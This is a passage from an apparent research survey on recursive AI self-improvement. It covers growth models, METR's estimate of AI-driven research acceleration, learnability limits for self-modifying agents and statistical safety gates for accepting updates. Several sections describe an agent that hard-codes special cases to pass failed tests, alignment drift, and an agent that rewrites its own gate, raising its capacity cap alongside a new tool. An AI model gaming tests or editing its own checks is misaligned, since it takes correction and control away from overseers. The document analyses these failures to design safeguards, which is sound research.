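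The 15% threshold is very uncertain, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that covers every stage of development, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That estimate lowers their threshold to between 7% and 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough if AI had made research more than about 3.2 times as productive. The 9% is also an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%. Their conclusion that the loop currently falls short is reasonable, but modest changes to the inputs could reverse it.

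### Gain, hardening and delay

A single threshold can't show how quickly acceleration would become visible or how long it would last. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay to the loop and lets research become harder as it advances. Capability, *x*, is a weighted average over a fixed set of tasks, and it rises as the logarithm of the cost of doing them falls. Because *x* is an average, it can rise while one skill gets worse.

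Recursive gain, *a*, is how strongly a rise in capability would speed up later research if nothing got in the way. Only a fraction χ of this gain survives testing, review and integration into the next model, so the realised gain is *g* = χ*a*. Frontier hardening, σ, is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. Their ratio is

*R* = χ*a*/σ.

If *R* is above 1, a small lead in capability grows over successive development cycles, and if it is below 1, the lead fades.

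To see why, suppose a small lead changes in proportion to e^(λ*t*), so that it grows if λ is positive. If capability is advancing at speed *v* and feedback takes a time τ to arrive, λ must satisfy

λ + *v*σ = *vg*e^(−λτ).

When λ is zero, the left side is *v*σ and the right side is *vg*. If *g* is larger than σ, the right side starts higher. As λ rises, the right side falls and the left side grows without limit, so the two are equal at some positive λ, and the lead grows. If *g* is smaller than σ, any λ that doesn't describe decay makes the left side at least *v*σ in size and the right side at most *vg*, so only a λ that describes decay can make them equal.

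The threshold therefore doesn't depend on speed or delay. A laboratory that buys more chips may progress faster without bringing *R* any closer to 1, unless the chips also strengthen the loop. Delay does limit how fast a lead can grow once *R* exceeds 1, because the lead can't multiply by more than *R* in each delay, however fast research becomes. With an *R* of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double. When *R* is just above 1, the lead grows so slowly that observers could easily mistake it for ordinary progress.

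Burtsev notes that this condition is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues found. If *x* is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and there is no delay, *R* exceeds 1 exactly when *E* does. The central estimates from Cunningham and colleagues correspond to an *R* of about 0.56.

Hardening can end a period of acceleration. Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm has a limit, set at *x* = 1, and that σ grows without bound as *x* approaches it. As long as the gain stays finite, *R* must eventually fall below 1. A scientific breakthrough might move the limit and start another period of acceleration. The simulations arbitrarily place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

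| Recursive gain *a* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, *R* stays above 1 only between about *x* = 0.11 and *x* = 0.30, well before AGI, but the early lead lasts. Burtsev chose the starting pace to match expert surveys and presents the dates as illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain or the hardening directly.

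Burtsev also models a network of several laboratories that learn from one another. Each laboratory can have an *R* below 1 while the network's *R* is above 1, just as mutual help destabilised coding and planning. In one simulation with three competing blocs, each bloc's *R* is below 1 but the network's is about 1.15. The model doesn't allow negative effects, so it can't produce the growing oscillations in the coding and planning example.

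### Limits from computing power, data, energy and capital

With a constant *E* above 1, these equations predict infinite efficiency in a finite time, so something they leave out must prevent it. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to work out when limited resources would prevent such a singularity. They start from the rule that capability *I* grows at a rate of *aI*^*p*. The time needed to pass from *I* to *I* + d*I* is d*I*/(*aI*^*p*), and the sum of these times up to infinite capability is finite only if *p* is above 1. If *I* starts at 1, *p* is 2 and *a* is 0.1 per year, capability reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine, and infinity after ten. If *p* is 1 instead, capability grows exponentially and reaches only 2.7 after ten years.

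Each resource adds to *p* its importance for progress multiplied by how quickly it grows with capability. Suppose capability contributes 0.6 by itself, and computing power has an importance of 0.5. If computing power rises in step with capability, *p* is 1.1 and a singularity follows. If computing power grows only half as fast because chip factories can't expand more quickly, *p* is 0.85 and there is no singularity.

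Computing power may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements work mainly at large scale. In their extreme example, better algorithms stop raising capability beyond a point set by the available computing power. But they also suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because computing power was growing, and that a system with a fixed supply might look for different ones.

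Data has diminishing returns. If a learner's error falls with the square root of the number of examples, it needs four times as much data to halve the error. Jafari and colleagues use results like this to bound how much extra data can contribute to *p*.

The framework bases its energy limit on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. Real chips are far less efficient, so the framework also sets limits based on memory and communication speeds, and the lowest of the three rates applies.

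These limits rule out less than Jafari and colleagues suggest when they list cases in which physical limits "alone guarantee no runaway". Their theorem caps growth at a resource rate multiplied by a function of capability, and it excludes a singularity only if that function doesn't rise too steeply. If a system's energy efficiency increases with the square of its capability, the theorem doesn't apply, and the model allows a singularity even at constant power. Even where the theorem applies, it allows exponential growth to continue indefinitely.

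The limit on capital has a similar condition. Capital grows through reinvestment, *rK*^ζ, and shrinks through depreciation and the cost of deploying AI. It can run away only if there is enough of it to begin with and ζ is above 1, meaning that doubling capital more than doubles reinvestment. Cunningham and colleagues include a comparable loop, in which better AI earns money to buy more chips and data. In principle, this loop could sustain acceleration without any improvement in algorithms.

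Another problem is that the capability score Jafari and colleagues recommend can't go to infinity. It measures how far a system's error on each benchmark is above the lowest possible error, so it reaches a maximum when every error is as low as it can be. They also define a second kind of singularity, in which the speed of improvement becomes infinite at a finite level of capability, and only that kind could occur on this scale.

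### Evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and also employs Cunningham, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

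METR's main estimate from benchmarks was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

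Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up below a factor of 2 in August, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

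The growth models don't establish whether the speedup compounds, so that has to be measured. METR's comparison would give the same result for a compounding speedup as for an assistant that doubled the speed of research once and never increased it again. A self-sustaining loop requires each new generation of models to speed up research enough to offset its growing difficulty. METR's estimate is strong evidence that AI capabilities now speed up research substantially, but it compares only two periods and doesn't measure the whole loop.

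The evidence from Google DeepMind measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of progress. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives the laboratory's internal figures up to September 2026. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite core parts.

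Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that recursive self-improvement was responsible for part of its recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes this as AI systems helping researchers to design, train and debug their successors. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own. AI can do a large share of the work while experiments, chips and human decisions still limit how fast it goes. His statement is therefore compatible with the internal figures.

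In Burtsev's model, the strength of the loop depends on how much of AI's contribution reaches the next system, so we can't infer it from the low share of autonomous changes either. People could guide nearly every change and still pass on most of the benefit if they worked quickly enough.

### Safety outside the loop

Faster progress on well-specified tasks could come with better or worse safety, and the growth models don't determine which. Cunningham and colleagues mention misalignment mainly because rapid progress would leave less time for safeguards. Jafari and colleagues prove that some controls, such as power caps, keep capability below a limit, but this doesn't establish whether a system below the limit pursues the right goals.

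How fast capabilities grow doesn't determine whether an agent stays aligned, as adding alignment drift to the coding and planning example shows. Suppose overseers correct 20% of any drift in each round, but each extra unit of coding ability adds 0.1 units of new drift. Since coding eventually grows by 10% a round, drift eventually grows at the same rate, and its size approaches a third of the extra coding ability. If better coding instead helps overseers find problems, so that each extra unit removes 0.1 units of drift per round, the agent becomes steadily better aligned. The largest eigenvalue is 1.1 in both cases because drift has no effect on coding or planning, so the two cases couldn't be told apart even with perfect measurements of the capability loops.

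If overseers restrict the agent whenever they notice drift, then drift does affect its other abilities. Coding ability raises drift, and drift holds back coding. This is the same pattern of opposite effects that produced growing oscillations. A strong but late response could therefore cause swings between rapid growth and heavy restriction, even though each restriction was a sensible reaction to earlier drift.

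## A learning limit on changing five parts of a system

A system can lose learnability despite a shared gradient direction or steady growth, as the coding agent does when it stores a special case for each failed test. Wang and colleagues ask how far an agent can change itself before good results on past examples stop being evidence about new ones. In the version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, the answer depends on one number, the capacity of the set of all predictors the agent could come to use.

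### What capacity measures

A predictor here is a rule that gives each input one of two labels, such as "this patch works" or "this patch fails". A family of predictors shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of the set, some predictor in the family gives exactly those labels. To shatter three inputs, a family must contain a predictor for each of their eight possible labellings. A family's capacity, also known as VC dimension after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the family shatters arbitrarily large sets, its capacity is infinite.

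Suppose each predictor approves only patches shorter than some cut-off, and the family has one predictor for each cut-off. This family shatters any single patch, because a predictor with a high cut-off approves it and one with a low cut-off rejects it. No predictor approves the longer of two patches and rejects the shorter, so the family can't shatter two patches and its capacity is 1. If each predictor has a lower limit as well as an upper one, the capacity is 2, because no predictor can approve the shortest and longest of three patches but reject the one in between.

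Capacity often rises with the number of adjustable settings, but they aren't the same. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the example of sine waves that label a point by whether the wave is above or below zero there. The only setting is the frequency, yet the family has infinite capacity, because a fast enough wave can produce any labelling of a suitably chosen set of points, however large.

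### Learning from an unknown source

A family of predictors is distribution-free learnable if, for any chosen error tolerance and risk of failure, some procedure can meet both with a fixed number of examples. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the risk is 1%, for example, the procedure must have at least a 99% chance of finding a predictor within 5 points of the best in the family. This standard is strict because the same number of examples has to be enough for every possible source of data. If a family meets it, a developer could decide how much data to collect knowing only that the source doesn't change and that the examples are independent.

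Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that a family meets this standard exactly when its capacity is finite. For a single predictor chosen in advance, the error on a large sample is almost certainly close to the true error. But when a predictor is chosen from many after seeing the data, its error on the sample may be low by chance. Finite capacity reduces this risk by limiting the number of ways the family can label the sample. A family with capacity 3 can label 100 examples in at most 166,751 ways, out of about 10³⁰. As the sample grows, the number of labellings grows only like a power of the sample size, while the probability that any given one is badly misleading shrinks exponentially. With enough examples, therefore, measured error is almost certainly close to true error for every predictor in the family. For capacity *d*, *m* examples and failure probability δ, the gap is at most a constant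 times √((*d* + ln(1/δ))/*m*).

A coin-flipping argument shows that when a family has infinite capacity, no number of examples is enough for every source. For any *m*, suppose a coin flip labels each of 2*m* inputs that the family shatters, and a learner receives *m* examples drawn from them at random. The learner sees at most half of the inputs and can only guess the labels of the others, because the labels it has seen carry no information about them. Its average error is therefore at least 25%, even though some predictor in the family gets every label right.

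### The five parts

Wang and colleagues divide a learner into five design parts. The examples below are for a coding agent.

| Design part | Example of a change | Effect on the available predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A new optimiser or learning rate | None, unless the setting also changes what the model can express |
| Representation | New input features or stored code templates | Can add predictors directly |
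| Architecture | More layers, or a separate planner | Can add predictors by changing what the agent can express |
| Substrate | A different machine or kind of memory | None between ordinary computers, apart from memory limits |
| Metacognition | A new rule for which changes to try or accept | Mainly filters the changes that the agent could make |

A new algorithm can't restore learnability once capacity is infinite, because the coin-flipping argument applies to every algorithm. If capacity is finite, the agent can switch algorithms freely as long as each one still finds the predictor with the fewest training errors. Wang and colleagues also give a bound for training by small gradient steps, which doesn't need this condition. If the step sizes add up to *M* and the slope and curvature constants are 1, the average gap between training error and true error is at most 2*M*e^*M*/*m*. With *m*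 = 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.0005 when *M* is 1 and 0.15 when *M* is 5. When *M* is 10, it is 44, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound also assumes that changing one training example wouldn't alter the schedule of steps. An agent that picks its next optimiser based on how well the last one fitted its data would usually break that assumption.

Changing the substrate can destroy learnability even when capacity stays small. For example, the task of learning an unknown cut-off among the whole numbers has capacity 1. A machine that can end its training in only *N* different states can produce at most *N* predictors. Any 2^*N* + 1 numbers include a pair that none of these predictors distinguishes. If the true cut-off lies between those two numbers and each makes up half the data, the machine is wrong half the time, however many examples it sees. Real computers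 also have finitely many states, but even a thousand bits of memory allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so this limit matters mainly for an agent that moves itself to a machine with very little memory.

### The theorem about the reachable family

In the model, an agent accepts a change when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, the score it uses to judge itself, which may differ from accuracy. The reachable family contains every predictor the agent could end up using under this rule, across all the evidence it might see.

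Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign at most *d* times, so it can't give alternating labels to *d* + 2 points, but it can give any labels to *d* + 1. The capacity is therefore *d* + 1, and it stays the same if the agent only switches optimisers. If the agent may also raise the degree by one whenever that increases its utility, with no limit on the degree, the reachable family can grow to include polynomials of every degree, which makes its capacity infinite.

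The relevant capacity is that of the union of all the predictors the agent can choose from, so limiting the capacity at each stage isn't enough. For example, if each architecture contains one fixed lookup table, it offers a single predictor and has capacity 0. But an agent that can choose among all such architectures after seeing the data can match any labels.

The main theorem is that the reachable family is distribution-free learnable exactly when its capacity is finite. The proof applies Vapnik and Chervonenkis's result to this family. If its capacity is finite, one bound on the gap between measured and true error covers every predictor the agent could choose along any path. If its capacity is infinite, the coin-flipping argument shows that the family is not distribution-free learnable. The theorem also covers changes of architecture if each architecture is treated as the set of predictors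 it makes available.

A real computer always has finite capacity. Labelling *k* inputs in every possible way takes 2^*k* different predictors, so an agent whose code, weights and memory fit into one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, has a capacity of at most eight billion. This agent is learnable under the theorem, but the general bound would require billions of examples. In practice, the important quantity is the capacity relative to the available data.

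An agent with infinite reachable capacity can still learn in a weaker sense. Sterkenburg explains that a sequence of families, each with finite capacity, supports "nonuniform" learning, in which the number of examples needed may depend on which predictor is best. Polynomials grouped by degree are one such sequence. The learner adds a penalty to each predictor's training error and chooses the predictor with the lowest total. With constants set to 1 and a standard choice of weights, the penalty with 10,000 examples is about 4 percentage points at degree 9 and 13 points at degree 99. The learner therefore chooses a polynomial of degree 99 over one of degree 9 only if its training error is at least about 9 points lower. The developer cannot work out in advance how much data the agent will need, but can still calculate a bound on the true error of whichever predictor it chooses.

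### An agent that values capacity

Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will increase their capacity without limit. They assume that the agent can always make a change that adds at least 1 to its capacity without worsening the best fit to the current evidence. They also assume that the agent's utility never falls when the fit improves, and that it includes a bonus that rises with capacity. Each such change raises utility, so the agent accepts it. After *t* changes, its capacity is at least *t* higher than at the start, so the reachable family has infinite capacity.

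The proof depends mainly on the capacity bonus, which few developers would include deliberately. A developer might include one by accident, for example by rewarding an agent for the number of tools it has built. Even a tiny bonus is enough, because the agent accepts any provable gain.

Without the bonus, growth depends on the evidence. An agent that adds special cases only to pass more tests will stop once it passes all of them, so it will add at most 500 special cases for a fixed suite of 500 tests. If new tests keep arriving and some have wrong answers, the agent will always have another failure to patch. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can therefore cross the boundary without any explicit reward for capacity, if it allows such changes and has no cap.

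### The Two-Gate rule

The proposed remedy is a gate that accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The capacity test requires every predictor the change makes available to belong to a reference family with capacity at most *K*. This family has to be fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, a set of examples kept apart from training. The validation test requires the new predictor's validation error to be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old one's, where τ is a chosen safety margin and ε is the largest gap between validation error and true error that is likely for any predictor in the reference family.

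The new predictor's true error is at most ε above its validation error, and the old predictor's true error is at most ε below its own. A measured improvement of 2ε + τ therefore means a true improvement of at least τ. Because the bound covers the whole reference family, the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of changes. According to an appendix, the agent needs fresh data if it bases its proposals on validation results, but the proof holds without it as long as the proposals stay inside the fixed family.

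This guarantee can make the gate reject even the best available predictor. Suppose the agent's true error is 0.30, the best attainable is 0.10, *K* is 100, there are 10,000 validation examples, and the margin is 0.02. With constants set to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, ε is √(103/10,000), or about 0.10, so the gate requires a measured improvement of about 0.22. Switching to the best predictor would reduce the true error by only 0.20, and the measured improvement would rarely differ from that by more than 0.02, so the gate would almost certainly reject the switch.

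Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least 0.02, so the agent could make at most ten. It would need far more data to make even a few. The next table gives the number of validation examples at which the gate would accept a change about half the time.

| True improvement | Validation examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13,000 |
| 0.10 | 64,000 |
| 0.05 | 460,000 |
| 0.03 | 4.1 million |

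If the true improvement is 0.02, equal to the margin, the gate will almost never accept the change, no matter how much data there is. These figures are optimistic because the constants in published bounds are usually larger than 1.

The theorem covers only average error, and protecting several abilities separately requires even larger improvements. If a developer splits the 10,000 validation examples equally between coding and planning and applies the gate to each, ε rises to about 0.14 for each ability, and both errors would have to fall by about 0.31. If both errors start at 0.30, even an agent that reduced them to zero would fail the test.

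The rule also guarantees that, with high probability, the agent's final predictor is close to the best one in its final family. But this predictor may be much worse than the best one in the reference family, because the agent can stop improving early.

### Gates that need less data

Much of this drawback comes from protecting against every predictor in the reference family at once. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate called REUSE that restricts what the agent learns from the evaluation instead of capping capacity. The agent is told which candidate the gate accepted, if any, but never sees scores or results on individual tasks.

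For a given starting point, each possible history of decisions then leads to a definite set of new candidates, so Sun and colleagues can count the histories and divide the allowed error among them. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is √(2*dL*/*n*), where *n* is the number of evaluation tasks, *d* is the share of tasks on which the old and new versions get different results, and *L* grows with the logarithm of the number of histories. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, an overall error level of 5%, and a *d* of 10%. The detectable gain is about 1.2 percentage points in the first round and about 4 points by round 200, after ten accepted changes. Two-Gate requires a gain of 22 points with the same amount of data.

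REUSE is consistent with the main theorem because it guarantees that accepted changes are real improvements, but not that the agent gets close to the best predictor it could reach. The logarithm of the number of histories also limits how closely the agent's choices can fit the evaluation data by chance, much as capacity does.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that predicts types of forest cover. A language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 30 times with each size of evaluation set. With 2,000 evaluation examples, a greedy rule that always took the candidate with the best measured gain accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on separate data. REUSE accepted about 96, all of them real improvements. Final accuracy gains were nearly identical, at 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points. A standard correction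 that divided the allowed error equally among all possible comparisons also avoided false improvements, but gained only 2.35 points. With 10,000 examples, REUSE and the greedy rule both gained 7.19 points. This is good evidence that a strict gate need not be as conservative as Two-Gate, although it comes from one small task with a single score.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, accept a weaker guarantee in return for more progress. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause more than a tolerable loss. It works like a series of bets on the new version, starting with a stake of 1. The stake grows when the new version does better on a task than the old one and shrinks when it does worse. The gate accepts a change when the stake reaches a threshold such as 20. If the change is unacceptable, the expected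 stake never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

The experiments tested TRUST on agents that revised their own harnesses for question answering and programming, using two language models. Under a greedy gate, an average of 45.59% of accepted changes were not improvements. With TRUST, the figure was 2.78%, and the average final gain was 24.84 percentage points, the highest of the gates compared. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much reusing the same validation tasks inflates the scores. The user has to choose that limit, and the proof no longer holds if the true inflation is larger.

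### Changing several parts together

In their proofs, Wang and colleagues change one design part and hold the others fixed. They say that if an agent changes several parts, the cap has to apply to the whole family it can reach by combining those changes, because changes to separate parts that are harmless alone can be harmful together.

The following example, which isn't in the paper, makes the difference between changing one part and changing both as large as possible. Suppose an agent answers "no" to every input and has an empty memory that no program reads. If it changes only the memory, it can store any list of inputs, but it still answers "no" to everything because nothing reads the list. If it changes only the program, it can add a reader that answers "yes" to every input on the list, but the list is empty, so every answer is still "no". In both cases the reachable family has one predictor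 and capacity 0. If the agent changes both, it can label any finite set of inputs in any way by listing the ones that should get a "yes". With unlimited memory, its capacity is infinite.

Making the changes one after the other doesn't help. If the agent fills its memory first and installs the reader later, a check of each change in isolation could pass the first because it adds no predictors. A cap on the joint family would work. For example, if the memory can hold at most 50 inputs, the capacity with the reader installed is exactly 50.

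Similar jumps occur in ordinary learning theory. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) studies people who slightly alter their own data to get a better decision from a classifier. It proves that expanding each region that receives a "yes" by a fixed distance can raise the capacity of a family of classifiers from 1 to infinity. The expanded family is then unlearnable, even though the original family and the expansion rule are both simple.

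A developer therefore needs a measure of capacity that stays valid when parts interact. Wang and colleagues call this the key open problem for applying their work. They allow a computable upper bound in place of the true capacity. However, the gate will block many useful changes if the bound is loose, and the guarantee fails if the bound doesn't account for interactions.

### Large models that generalise anyway

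A natural objection is that modern neural networks have enormous capacity and still work well on new data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes "benign overfitting", in which a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts well. It also describes "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models get larger. Capacity-based bounds don't predict this. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), such bounds often allow error rates above 100% for deep networks.

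Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the size of the family is the wrong thing to measure, because a learner with a very flexible family can still generalise if it is biased towards simple predictors. In one example, a polynomial of degree 150 describes simple data well because the penalty on each term increases with its degree. The same polynomial can also fit pure noise, which shows that its family is very flexible.

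Wilson uses a bound that depends on the chosen predictor rather than on the whole family of predictors. If a predictor can be written in *C* bits, its true error exceeds its training error by at most about √((0.69*C* + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of training examples. The number of weights affects the bound only by changing how many bits the compressed predictor needs. With a 1,000-bit predictor, 10,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the gap is at most 0.19.

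Bounds of this general kind are now informative for real language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives one that becomes tighter as models grow, if the amount of training data grows in proportion. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* gives a different bound that beats random guessing for GPT-2 Small after about 55,000 examples and for the much larger Gemma-2B after about 28,000. Beating random guessing is a low bar, but these results show that a larger model need not have a weaker guarantee.

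Wang and colleagues agree that large models can generalise, but argue that a fixed model, however large, differs from an agent that keeps accepting changes that increase its capacity. Implicit preferences for simple solutions may protect the agent for a while, but they do not guarantee protection for every source of data.

The reply is correct about that guarantee, but it doesn't show that growing capacity will do harm on real data or that a cap is the only protection. Wilson's bound also applies to a self-modifying agent if someone fixes in advance how predictors are written and counts everything the agent uses, including its memory and code. Suppose a special case adds 100 bits to the 1,000-bit predictor. The bound on the gap rises by about 0.009, so the special case has to fix at least 90 of the 10,000 training examples to be worthwhile. This penalty would stop an agent from patching one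 test at a time, but would still let it grow as its evidence grew.

### An agent that can edit its own gate

All of these protections work only if the agent can't change the rules that apply to it. If it could rewrite the language in which it describes predictors, it could give a huge lookup table a one-letter name, and the table would then count as very simple. An agent under the Two-Gate rule could raise *K* from 100 to a million, or set the margin to zero.

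An agent can do this without a general dislike of being restricted, because in the model it accepts any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility. Raising the cap alone doesn't immediately raise utility, since the agent's predictions stay the same. But a single change that raises the cap and installs a tool the old cap would have blocked may do so. Like the memory and its reader, the two parts have an effect together that neither has alone.

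A second gate could check changes to the first, but then the agent might change the second, and so on. Wang and colleagues mention three ways to stop this regress. Developers can make the gate unchangeable, have something outside the agent enforce it, or require every change to the gate to preserve the same cap on the reachable family. The last option would work by induction. If the current gate accepts only successors that keep the cap and apply the same requirement to their own successors, the cap survives any number of changes.

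Each gate would then have to establish what its successor will accept in every future situation, which is much harder than measuring an error rate on 10,000 examples. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. An external gate avoids it, but only while the agent can't access whatever enforces the gate. Relying on later correction is also risky. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent whose capacity has grown without limit may no longer generalise from a finite number of corrections.

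## A limit on safety gates that classify updates

Even a gate that the agent can't edit may sometimes approve an unsafe update, and these mistakes add up over a long series of updates. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that this puts a mathematical limit on gates that classify updates, but that gates that verify them can escape it. The limit follows from its assumptions, but the contrast between the two kinds of gate is much weaker, because the limit depends on how much information a gate has about each update, and a classifier can get more by running more tests.

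### Two demands on a gate

Suppose a gate judges an endless series of proposed updates. Let δ be the chance that it accepts an unsafe proposal, and *a* the chance that it accepts a safe one. Both can change from one proposal to the next.

To limit risk, Scrivens requires the values of δ to add up to a finite total, however long the series runs. A gate with a constant δ of 1% fails this requirement. After 500 unsafe proposals, the chance that it has rejected them all is below 1% and keeps falling towards zero as more arrive. If the total is finite, each δ is below 1 and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it never accepts an unsafe update is above zero even over an endless series.

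The progress condition requires the values of *a* to add up to infinity, so that the expected number of accepted safe updates has no upper limit. This requirement is weak, since a gate that accepts the *n*th safe proposal with probability 1/*n* meets it, even though such a gate needs more than 12,000 safe proposals to accept ten on average.

Either demand is easy to meet alone, but the theorem is about meeting both.

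### Deriving the limit

The proof assumes that safe and unsafe updates can look the same to the gate. For an update with a given appearance, let *w* be the share of safe proposals that look that way divided by the share of unsafe proposals that do. If short patches make up 30% of safe proposals and 10% of unsafe ones, *w* is 3 for a short patch. A gate that accepts only short patches then accepts 10% of unsafe proposals (δ) and 30% of safe ones (*a*). In general, *a* is the average of *w* over unsafe proposals, with rejected proposals counted as zero.

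Because (*w* − *t*)² is never negative, *w* is at most *t*/2 + *w*²/(2*t*) for any positive number *t*. Averaging both sides over unsafe proposals, again with rejected ones counted as zero, gives

*a* ≤ *t*δ/2 + *M*/(2*t*),

where *M* is the average of *w*² over all unsafe proposals. Choosing *t* = √(*M*/δ) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes

*a* ≤ √(*M*δ).

This is the simplest case of Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product. More generally, if the average of *w*^α is finite for some α above 1, then *a* ≤ *C*δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α and *C* is a constant.

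For example, suppose the gate receives one number for each update, and these numbers follow one bell curve for safe updates and another for unsafe ones. If the separation between the curves' centres is 1 standard deviation, *M* is about 2.72. If the gate may accept only one in 10,000 unsafe updates, the bound limits it to accepting 1.65% of safe ones. The best possible gate, which accepts the updates with the highest *w*, lets through only 0.33% of safe ones.

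Suppose the permitted risk on the *n*th proposal is 1/*n*³, so the risks add up to about 1.2. The square-root bound then limits *a* to 1.65/*n*^1.5, and these limits add up to about 4.3. The gate would therefore accept fewer than five safe updates on average, even if it ran forever.

The same argument works for any power law 1/*n*^*p* with *p* above 1, as long as the average of *w*^α is finite for some α larger than *p*/(*p* − 1). The product *p*β is then above 1, so the values of *a* have a finite sum. When *p* is 2, the square-root bound isn't enough, because it is proportional to 1/*n*, which has an infinite sum. An α of 3 works, because the bound then falls as 1/*n*^(4/3).

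### Risk that falls more slowly

The theorem doesn't cover every schedule with a finite total. For example, a permitted risk proportional to 1/(*n*(ln *n*)²) has a finite sum but falls more slowly than any power law with an exponent above 1. With the two bell curves, the best gate's acceptance rate for safe updates exceeds its risk by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln *n*. The expected number of accepted safe updates is therefore infinite, so an ordinary classifier meets both demands.

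Scrivens describes power laws as covering all practically relevant risk budgets. But a power law with an exponent close to 1 can still allow a lot of progress. With an exponent of 1.01, a total risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the limit on accepted safe updates is finite but larger than 10²⁰.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies a gate that accepts an update only if a statistical test shows that it is an improvement, and gives a stronger condition that closes the loophole. The condition is that *w* never exceeds some fixed number. If that number is 20, *a* can never exceed 20δ, so with a total risk of 1 the gate accepts at most 20 good updates on average, whichever schedule it uses. Bell curves don't meet this condition because *w* has no upper limit in their tails.

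### A million updates

For a finite series, the best policy is to divide the risk budget equally, because each extra unit of risk raises the acceptance probability by less than the one before. If the budget is 1 and the gate classifies a million proposals, each δ is one in a million. With a separation of 1, the best gate then accepts a safe proposal with probability 0.0000872. The expected number of accepted safe updates is about 87 if all the proposals are safe, and half that if half of them are unsafe.

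The number of safe updates accepted grows slowly with the length of the series. The best gate would accept about 9 out of 100, 18 out of 1,000 and 33 out of 10,000. Separation has a much larger effect, as the figures for a million safe proposals show.

| Separation | Safe updates accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 4 | 226,000 |

Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three simulated robots. If those figures are typical, a gate with such poor information is hardly better than chance.

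But running more tests on each update increases the separation. If one test gives a separation of 1, the average of *k* independent tests gives a separation of √*k*. With 23 tests per update, the best gate accepts about 517,000 of the million safe proposals, with the same total risk of 1. This is slightly more than the 500,000 that Scrivens's verifier would accept at its assumed rate of 50%.

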